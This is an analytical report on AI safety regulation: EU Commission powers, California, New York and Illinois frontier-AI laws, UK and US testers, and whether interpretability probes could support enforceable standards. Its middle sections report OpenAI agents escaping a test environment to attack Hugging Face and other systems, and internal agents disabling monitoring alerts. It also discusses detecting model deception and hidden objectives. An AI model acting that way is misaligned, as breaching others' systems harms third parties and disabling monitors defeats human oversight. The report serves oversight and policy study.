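| Article 91, request for information | It asks for the transcripts, the elicitation methods and any results from a helpful-only version. The developer sends a summary and leaves out the helpful-only results | A legal basis and a stated purpose, but no proof of wrongdoing |
| Article 92, evaluation | It orders access to the helpful-only version and the weights | Grounds for saying that the documents are insufficient, and a reason why this access suits the question |
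| Article 92, testing by experts | The helpful-only version gives correct help on 31 of 40 tasks | Independent experts, and a record detailed enough for the developer's own experts to check |
| Article 93, corrective measures | It asks for stronger safeguards, or for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For new safeguards, a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
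| Article 101, fine | It sends preliminary findings, considers the reply and decides | Proof of an infringement, committed intentionally or negligently |

The 31 correct answers are alarming, but the developer would pay a fine only for something it did or failed to do. There are two main possible grounds.

The Commission could argue that the original evaluation fell short of the state of the art. The developer would answer that there is no agreed state of the art, and it could probably find an expert to say that many companies test the same way. The Code would help the Commission because it describes the elicitation that a developer should have attempted, but this would still be a dispute between experts about methods.

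The omitted results would be a simpler basis for a fine. If the developer's records show that it already had the helpful-only scores, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission would have to prove that the developer was asked for the results, had them and, at least through negligence, left them out. It wouldn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The first fine connected to an inadequate safety test may therefore be for the developer's answer about the test.

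The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This developer, with a turnover of €20 billion, could be fined up to €600 million. It would first have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could examine the Commission's file. The Commission generally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, but each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

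Because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm during this process, the regulation allows interim measures even before proceedings open, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require urgency, a risk of serious damage, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. If the developer instead offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

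A recall is probably the less likely outcome. Regnier said in September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than the fine.

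### Cost, secrecy and 40 officials

Testing to the Code's standard costs money, and a company that also has to satisfy regulators elsewhere may have to do similar work several times. Christoph proposes making the European paperwork good enough for other countries to accept, so that compliance would replace duplicate tests. The Commission more modestly points to the Code as a ready-made route, and Virkkunen says her officials are advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. Cost is a weak objection from companies that spend billions on training, though a smaller developer that has only just crossed the compute threshold has a fairer case.

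The concern about confidentiality is harder to dismiss. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and every extra organisation that holds them is another target for theft. The regulation requires outside experts to keep adequate security protocols and lets the Commission end their appointment if they don't. It has much less detail on how the Commission would protect weights on its own machines. It would be safest to leave the weights with the developer and run the tests there, which the regulation's wording on internal access and hosting infrastructure allows.

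It is unclear whether the AI Office has the capacity to do all this. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety before the powers took effect. Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Virkkunen cited its authority instead, replying that requests for information and access to models would be mandatory from August. The three researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents for much of their analysis, and the AI Office may soon have to investigate two companies at once.

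The AI Office has support from ENISA and advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing. It can hire panel members as evaluators without an open call. These resources might be enough for one or two thorough evaluations a year, but hardly for routine checks on every frontier release. For those, it will have to rely on the evaluators that developers choose.

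The AI Office is therefore trying to define who is qualified to do that work. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a scoring system for external evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission published the workshop report in October as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the risk area and how to test models, and should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the scoring system, which is still a proposal, but asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence.

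A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation, which companies currently offer on their own terms. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should get, on what grounds a company may redact their findings, and how to resolve a dispute about scope, such as the one Apollo and OpenAI were having in early December. A workshop can't create a legal duty, but the Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If the AI Office concludes that embedded evaluators are part of the state of the art for some risks, a developer that refuses them may have to explain why its own methods are as good.

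## How do the United States and the United Kingdom use safety tests?

In the United States and Britain, the officials who test frontier models can't penalise developers. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation run these tests, but only if the developer agrees. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let an attorney general seek fines over a company's safety documents, but the attorneys general don't test models.

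### California makes companies keep their own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose combined revenue with affiliated companies exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages its own internal use of models. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. Giving a model to an outside evaluator for testing doesn't count as releasing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule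 it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but it doesn't prescribe any test. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run an uplift study before releasing any model with strong biology skills. If it skips the study, the attorney general can sue it for breaching its framework. If it runs the study, gets an alarming result and publishes a reassuring summary, the attorney general can sue it for making a materially misleading statement. But if the company promised only a multiple-choice quiz, it complies by running the quiz, even if the result proves little. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

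A statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly relied on a weak test would therefore have a defence, and the case would probably become a dispute between experts about whether relying on the test was reasonable.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large developer. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

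### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's duties and adds an independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor every year both start in January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in the country.

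The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to test any model. The auditor's report must explain material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the methods and the information that the auditor reviewed.

Such an audit would be good at finding operational failures. If Anthropic's framework had promised to run bioweapon classifiers on all traffic, an auditor could have checked that promise against operating records and discovered that the classifiers weren't running on contractor chats. An auditor would be less useful in the dispute over whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of research, because both sides had the data and disagreed about what it meant. Developers also now release models every few weeks, so by the time an annual audit appears, the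 company may have replaced most of the models it covers.

Auditors must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require them to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. However, the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

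The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It must also send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The Act entitles them only to redacted copies, yet it exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, perhaps because the legislature expected them to obtain some during investigations.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for later violations. An audit that finds the company departed from its framework does not itself result in a fine, but it gives the attorney general a signed account of those departures.

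Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" without setting up a body to certify it. Lawmakers elsewhere have looked at this gap. Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern independent verification and a registry of AI auditors. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire to perform audits. A Virginia law, SB 384, directs state officials to study whether a system of such organisations is feasible. Licensing could keep out auditors who don't understand frontier models, but it could also leave developers with very few auditors to choose from.

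### New York makes developers register

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It replaced a computation-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

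The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and three people whom officials can contact. None of the listed items concerns test results. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the statements and can require other information in them, so it might eventually ask about safety. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

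The office could still make a practical difference. Large developers pay for its work, and it has to agree to any alternative schedule for reports on internal use, whereas in California a company only has to announce one. New York's law also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. That wording, which California's law lacks, may give New York's attorney general a better argument against a vague framework.

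The three states use the same thresholds for computation and revenue. Their other main terms are:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Evidence due from large developers | Framework, summaries of risk assessments and their results, reports on internal use | The same, and a disclosure statement at least every two years | The same, and a yearly disclosure statement and audit |
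| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

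Employees can be another source of evidence. California and Illinois protect staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. DLA Piper points out that the RAISE Act has no such protections.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The July attack on Hugging Face looks like exactly what an incident law should cover, since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company. But SB 53 probably didn't oblige OpenAI to report it. The law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways:

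| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | The agents attacked another company's servers, with no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported deaths or injuries |
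| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause an actual death or injury. The Assembly committee's analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

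The last category is the only one that might have applied. City & State PA (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The exception for tests seems a poor fit for the attack, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI itself. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that the agents didn't deceive it, or that the attack didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

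A later discovery comes closer to meeting the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary internal work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply, but the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

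The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report about either event, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information each year from January 2027.

New York and Illinois use essentially the same four categories. They require developers to report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but only if the event falls into one of those categories. A better definition would include any escape from a test environment that reaches somebody else's systems, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Regulators would then learn about near misses, which are the most useful incidents for preventing a catastrophe.

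### California sues OpenAI anyway

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and the Associated Press describes the case without mentioning that law. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state could in principle use it to allege a breach of SB 53, but the emphasis in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) is on "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices.

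The older laws are easier for the state to use because Bonta doesn't have to show that anybody died or that the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more than a $1 million fine. But neither claim comes with a standard for adequate testing, so the court would have to decide how secure a test environment should be. OpenAI can also repeat its spokesman Drew Pusateri's reply that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem.

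The main allegation is that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which Bonta's office says made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The office says that the attack lasted more than two days and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and got into outside databases, including government ones with sensitive health information. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

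The deception claim is based on the contrast between these events and OpenAI's assurances that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. Consumer law may therefore apply if a developer tells the public that it contains dangerous models safely and its records show otherwise, even where no AI law requires the developer to make that promise.

Besides the October report about disabled monitoring, the complaint cites research OpenAI published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Such findings help the state argue that OpenAI knew about the danger.

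Companies might test less or write vaguer system cards, because a developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them gives prosecutors more evidence than one that barely looks. Courts could weaken this incentive by treating a missing test as a failure in itself and giving credit to companies that find a problem and promptly fix it. OpenAI would want such credit here, since it says it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

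The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence from an unwilling company, even with legal powers. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to passages from the complaint in The Vanguard USA, taken from CyberScoop, OpenAI responded with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has tested the allegations.

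Other states may follow California. In an August letter to OpenAI's chief executive, a coalition of attorneys general wrote that the company might have violated state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. Like Bonta, they relied on general laws that were not written for frontier AI.

### What the federal government adds

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the center finds a dangerous ability, it can tell the developer, but the agreements give it no power to block a release. The White House accord, which OpenAI cites in support of its embedded assessments, is also voluntary.

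Federal agreements could still affect what the states can demand. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement counted as such a contract and required secrecy about a result, the developer could argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to disclose that result. It would have to show a real conflict, not just a general preference for confidentiality.

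State law can also make federal guidance enforceable. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of the state's own rules, if it is at least as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard violates SB 53 if it fails to meet it. California could therefore enforce guidance from the center that carries no penalties of its own. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

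Congress could remove most of this by overriding, or "pre-empting", the state laws. Pre-emption is one of the main issues around the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and rival federal drafts. Developers understandably want one set of rules, but the three state laws are already so similar that the benefit would be modest. Much could be lost if a federal law replaced binding duties with voluntary ones.

The effect of any pre-emption clause would depend on its wording. A narrow clause could cancel state rules about frontier models but leave alone general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, so California's suit could continue. A broad clause might stop states from using any law to police how companies develop AI. Lawmakers could also set a federal minimum and let states go further, which would preserve the Illinois audits.

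### Britain's testers depend on an invitation

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the most experienced government tester of frontier models, but it can't make a company hand over a model or delay a launch. It negotiates access with each developer, and the terms vary. It had detailed access to OpenAI's biology safeguards but only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of the institute's findings appear in the developer's own system card, as with Opus 4.6. The institute publishes others under its own name, such as those on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. These are more useful to the public because the developer doesn't decide how to present them. When the institute reports a problem privately, the company can fix it before release, as Brundage and colleagues found.

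A private warning can be more effective than a slow lawsuit because the people who receive it can change the model immediately, but it works only if they choose to do so. The Astra result created no legal obstacle to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although OpenAI could take it into account. If the institute criticised a company too harshly, the company could offer less access next time.

The institute's lack of coercive power has one advantage, because a company may be more willing to show unfinished models and weak safeguards to a tester that can't fine it. If Britain gave the institute the power to stop releases, developers might involve lawyers earlier and volunteer less. Britain could leave testing with the institute and give a separate regulator the power to demand access and act on the results, but companies would soon realise that anything they showed to one could reach the other.

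### One bad result, several possible responses

Suppose a pre-release uplift study finds that a new model substantially helps beginners make a known pathogen, and the developer plans to release it with weak safeguards.

| Arrangement | How officials might learn of the result | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published summary, with redactions where disclosure would endanger the public | Seek up to $1 million if the summary misleads or the release breaches the framework |
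| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same kind of summary | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, on the same grounds |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | The summary and, later, the annual audit | The same as in New York, with the auditor's findings as evidence |
| Nuisance and consumer law in California | An investigation, a subpoena or a public incident | Ask a court to order changes and take away profits |
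| UK and US government testers | Their own tests, if the developer gives them access | Warn the developer; the British institute can also publish findings |

None of the three state laws would make the result itself a violation or require the developer to wait for official approval. The European Commission could demand stronger safeguards or restrict the model.

In the three states, the outcome depends mostly on what the company wrote in its framework. If it promised not to release such a model without strong safeguards, the attorney general has a straightforward case. If the framework leaves the decision to the company's leaders, and they report the result honestly but release the model anyway, the company may not have violated SB 53.

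## Could interpretability findings support enforceable safety standards?

Neither the EU AI Act nor any American state law sets limits on a model's internals. The European Commission can probably demand enough access to record a model's activations, but no rule specifies which findings would count against the developer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggested that knowledge of a model's internals could help companies meet the Act's evaluation duties, but called it uncertain how technical progress would translate into better governance. Some developers now use probes routinely, so regulators have a practical reason to consider how they could use the results.

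### What an enforceable standard needs

An enforceable standard for a model's internals would need a defined property, a threshold, a repeatable measurement with known error rates, access for inspectors, resistance to gaming, and a way to contest the result. Drink-driving limits meet these requirements. The law names a substance and a maximum amount, and the police can demand a sample and test it with calibrated instruments whose errors are known. The driver can't easily change the reading, and a second test can settle a dispute.

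American federal courts already require some of this from expert witnesses. As *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) summarises the rule, an expert's method must be testable and have a known or potential error rate, and the expert must apply it reliably to the facts of the case. Current interpretability methods meet these requirements unevenly:

| Requirement | Probes | Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Causal interventions |
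|---|---|---|---|
| Defined property | Achievable for a topic or a specified kind of lie, but not yet for a "hidden objective" | Weak, because somebody names the features after training | Good for one behaviour on one set of prompts |
| Repeatable measurement | Good if everyone uses the same data, code and threshold | Depends on the dictionary and on who names its features | Poor for whole circuits, better for a single steering experiment |
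| Known error rates | Known only for the kinds of text in the test set | Unknown for concepts missing from the dictionary | No general rate, and side effects can mislead |
| Threshold | Easy to set for one model, but may not suit another | No agreed level | A minimum effect is possible, but any number is fairly arbitrary |
| Access for the checker | Activations | Activations and a dictionary for that model | Permission to alter the model while it runs |
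| Resistance to gaming | Doubtful if the developer knows the probe | Doubtful for the same reason | Perhaps better, but largely untested |
| A way to contest the result | Either side can rerun the probe, but nobody can observe the model's beliefs | Experts can dispute a feature's name | Experts can reach opposite answers with reasonable settings |

Probes come closest to meeting the listed requirements. Their main weakness is that probes trained to detect lies do much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, so an error rate measured in the laboratory may not apply to the model under investigation. Sparse autoencoders are better for suggesting what to test than for proving a violation.

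### Would two analysts find the same mechanism?

Causal methods look attractive for legal use because they test what makes a model behave as it does. Researchers often use them to find a circuit, the small set of connections inside a model that supposedly produces a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether competent analysts using different but defensible settings would reach the same conclusion about a circuit.

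The experiment used GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, and a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations of settings, all of them from published work. One of the seven methods for finding circuits failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations. Mahale then used a fixed rule to translate each resulting circuit into a statement that a company could file under the EU AI Act. (The relevant documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, not specifically to frontier models.)

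Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two of these picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour came mainly from the model's early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it came from the late layers. A company and a regulator could therefore both work carefully and still contradict each other.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is stable enough to file. If π* is the share of analyses that reach the most common conclusion, and α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate, the evidence qualifies when:

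π* ≥ 1 − α

A regulator that tolerates 20% disagreement would need a share of 80%, about twice what the experiment found.

Repeating the analysis and averaging wouldn't help much, because random variation caused almost none of the disagreement. A regulator could instead prescribe the settings, but fixing the most influential one, the metric for scoring a circuit, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Fixing all of them would produce agreement automatically, but it wouldn't show that the prescribed settings give the right answer.

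The circuits contained real information, since they agreed more often than random circuits of the same size. The experiment covers only one old model and one task. It also gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real analysts would probably favour a few popular settings and disagree less.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argued in May 2026 that governments need internal evidence despite its immaturity, because outputs can't settle some of the claims that matter most. They say a law or policy has an "audit gap" when independent evaluators can usually get less access than its accepted evidence implicitly assumes. They reviewed 21 instruments, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and concluded that none gave evaluators enough access to assess every claim.

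Their table of claim types makes the argument more clearly than their review of the laws:

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness is within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

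This seems broadly right, but the table omits the claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, which developers often need to make about weapons and hacking. Black-box tests are weak evidence for that claim too. Training the model further on the dangerous task would probably test the claim better than a probe would.

Even if interpretability is necessary, it may not be sufficient. Orgad and colleagues agree that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without it, but Seth and Sankarapu accept that current methods can't close the gap on their own.

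### Do the laws really demand the impossible?

Seth and Sankarapu rate each instrument green, amber or red according to whether independent evaluators can verify the relevant claims. They assign California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act the same access level, behavioural tests plus documents, but rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. One of their diagrams also puts SB 53 at a deeper level of access than their table does.

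By their own definition, the colour should depend on the difference between *A* and *V*, but they rate SB 53 red by asking whether behavioural tests and documents could prove claims that they think the law requires, including the absence of hidden objectives. Amber would fit better, because outside evaluators can already run such tests and often get some documents.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, doesn't mention hidden objectives. The law requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades control, but it doesn't require them to certify that a model is free of hidden objectives or anything else.

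Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but the law allows up to $1 million per violation. The SB 53 row is one of only four, out of 21, that they report checking against the original text. Elsewhere they refer to four red rows when their table has three, apparently because they count California's vetoed SB 1047 twice. These errors make their ratings a poor basis for comparing laws.

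These mistakes don't refute the main argument, which depends on what outputs can prove, but they weaken the claim that legislators are demanding proof nobody can supply. Seth and Sankarapu consider whether many laws deliberately regulate a company's process because absolute verification is unattainable, and this is the better reading of SB 53. The European gap has also narrowed since May, at least formally, because the Commission's July regulation lets it ask for model weights.

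### A pilot for internal evidence

The proposed remedy is a voluntary pilot in which a developer would make a testable claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer would support the claim with a probe that predicts refusals, a patching experiment that identifies the parts of the model responsible, and a comparison that shows the mechanism appearing during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the model's weights from leaving, and publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the evidence.

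The pilot sets numerical minimums, which the developer can't negotiate down. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, and disabling the identified components must change refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The before-and-after comparison must show some increase. The verifier works within a fixed computing budget, for example one day on a single high-end chip.

This would be a useful experiment, but it doesn't test the claims that motivated it. Anyone can observe refusals in a model's outputs, and a model with a hidden objective could still refuse. The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can settle using a set of held-out examples, and nobody has such a set for the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. The experiment could show why a model refuses, which might help predict whether the refusal will hold up under attack.

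The 0.95 minimum is also less demanding than it looks. If the probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 means the probe catches only about half of the relevant cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. A legal standard should therefore specify the detection and false-alarm rates directly.

### Evidence packages and small public models

Even accurate internal evidence can mislead the person who reads it. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had an AI auditor write 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The passage and instructions stayed the same while the supporting evidence varied. Some packages contained notes and quotations from the passage. Others contained SAE features, steering results and similar evidence from inside a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5:

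| Evidence package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and quotations | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

When the auditor had internal evidence, it cited about ten items per report instead of four. This made its reports look better supported, even though their claims were less well grounded. It cited nearly as many items when Yoo secretly gave it internal evidence from a different case. Of the 60 reports written with this mismatched evidence, 39 were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

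In a separate patching experiment, Yoo found an effect in two layers for one of two tasks, but it disappeared when the prompt was framed differently. An expert challenging such a finding in court could start with this sensitivity to framing.

The study used small models and concerned policy documents rather than the safety of a frontier model, but its mismatched packages are still worth copying. A regulator could occasionally give its reviewers internal evidence from the wrong model and see whether they notice. If they don't, their approval of the real packages means little.

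*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring every company that releases a frontier model to publish a miniature version within one to three months. The miniature would have 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, train on the same data, and learn to imitate the larger model. Far more people could then examine the evidence, because outsiders could study the miniature's internals without access to the original. The four researchers work at Martian, an AI company.

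They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, but this is hard to reconcile with training on identical data. The estimate includes 5,700 chip-hours for the main training, enough for roughly 170 billion tokens if each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, whereas frontier developers train on trillions of tokens. Training on ten trillion tokens would cost about $4 million at the same prices, which these companies could still easily afford.

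It is harder to know whether findings would transfer. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment that used a half-billion-parameter model to find a steering vector that suppressed a planted backdoor. When translated for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the vector cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. The largest model in the steering experiments they cite has 8 billion parameters. Analogs could help researchers develop tools, but testing them can't show that the original model is safe. A hidden objective may depend on abilities that the small model lacks, and training the small model to imitate the large model's ordinary answers may not copy the objective.

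### Why a good probe can justify an investigation but not a fine

Suppose a regulator has a probe that catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. This is at the lower end of the performance that Seth and Sankarapu cite from earlier research. The regulator scans 100,000 replies, of which one in 1,000 is deceptive:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
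| Honest replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. The alarms are still very useful for an investigation, because staff can see nearly all of the deceptive replies by reading 1,094 instead of 100,000. At ten minutes each, reading those 1,094 replies would take one person about 180 hours.

An alarm is poor grounds for a penalty because it is about ten times as likely to be false as true. For 95% of alarms to be right, the probe could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 99,900 honest replies. Showing a false-alarm rate that low would require testing the probe on around 60,000 honest replies without a single false alarm.

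A regulator could treat the total number of flags as evidence of lying without identifying individual lies, but only if it knew the false-alarm rate precisely. At a rate of 1%, an entirely honest model would get about 1,000 flags, and chance would typically move this by only 30 or so, which makes 1,094 look significant. But if the rate were 1.1%, the honest model would get about 1,100.

It takes a lot of data to pin the rate down that precisely. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* suggests bounding a method's true error rate with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds with probability 1 − δ after *n* tests:

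true rate ≤ measured rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With ten false alarms in 1,000 honest test replies, this gives an upper bound of 4.9% at 95% confidence. A more exact calculation for rare errors gives about 1.7%, which is still much too high to interpret a difference of 94 flags. Both bounds hold only if the test replies resemble those in the case, so neither accounts for an unfamiliar kind of lie.

A second method would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the probe and its errors were unrelated to the probe's, about 90% of the replies flagged by both would be deceptive. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many errors, so a record of what the model did would be a better second source of evidence.

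Even proof that a model lied wouldn't by itself establish a violation, because SB 53 and the AI Act penalise the developer's conduct, such as concealing the problem or failing to assess it when required.

### Four legal uses, from disclosure to a hard limit

The less a legal decision depends on the internal evidence being right, the sooner that evidence can be used. These are the main options, in rising order of demand:

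| Legal role | Evidence today | Existing power that could carry it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Sufficient, since some developers already publish probe and steering results | SB 53's transparency reports; the EU's Model Reports and document requests | A duty to run internal tests, and a common format |
| Trigger for further testing | Promising, because probes are useful for selecting transcripts | A Commission evaluation under Article 92; in California, whatever the company's framework promises | A trigger level, a deadline, and rules for closing an alarm |
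| Corroboration in a safety case | Limited, mostly from models with planted objectives | The EU's Model Reports; Illinois audits, if the company's framework includes such evidence | Realistic miss rates and independent reproduction |
| Pass-or-fail limit | Inadequate for deception or hidden objectives | None sets such a limit, though the Commission can restrict a model over a substantiated systemic risk | Reliable error rates, a threshold that works across models, and resistance to gaming |

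A company can meet a disclosure duty by reporting a probe's results accurately, even if the probe is wrong. SB 53 already prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that redacts its published documents must keep the redacted information for five years, so an attorney general could later check what it left out.

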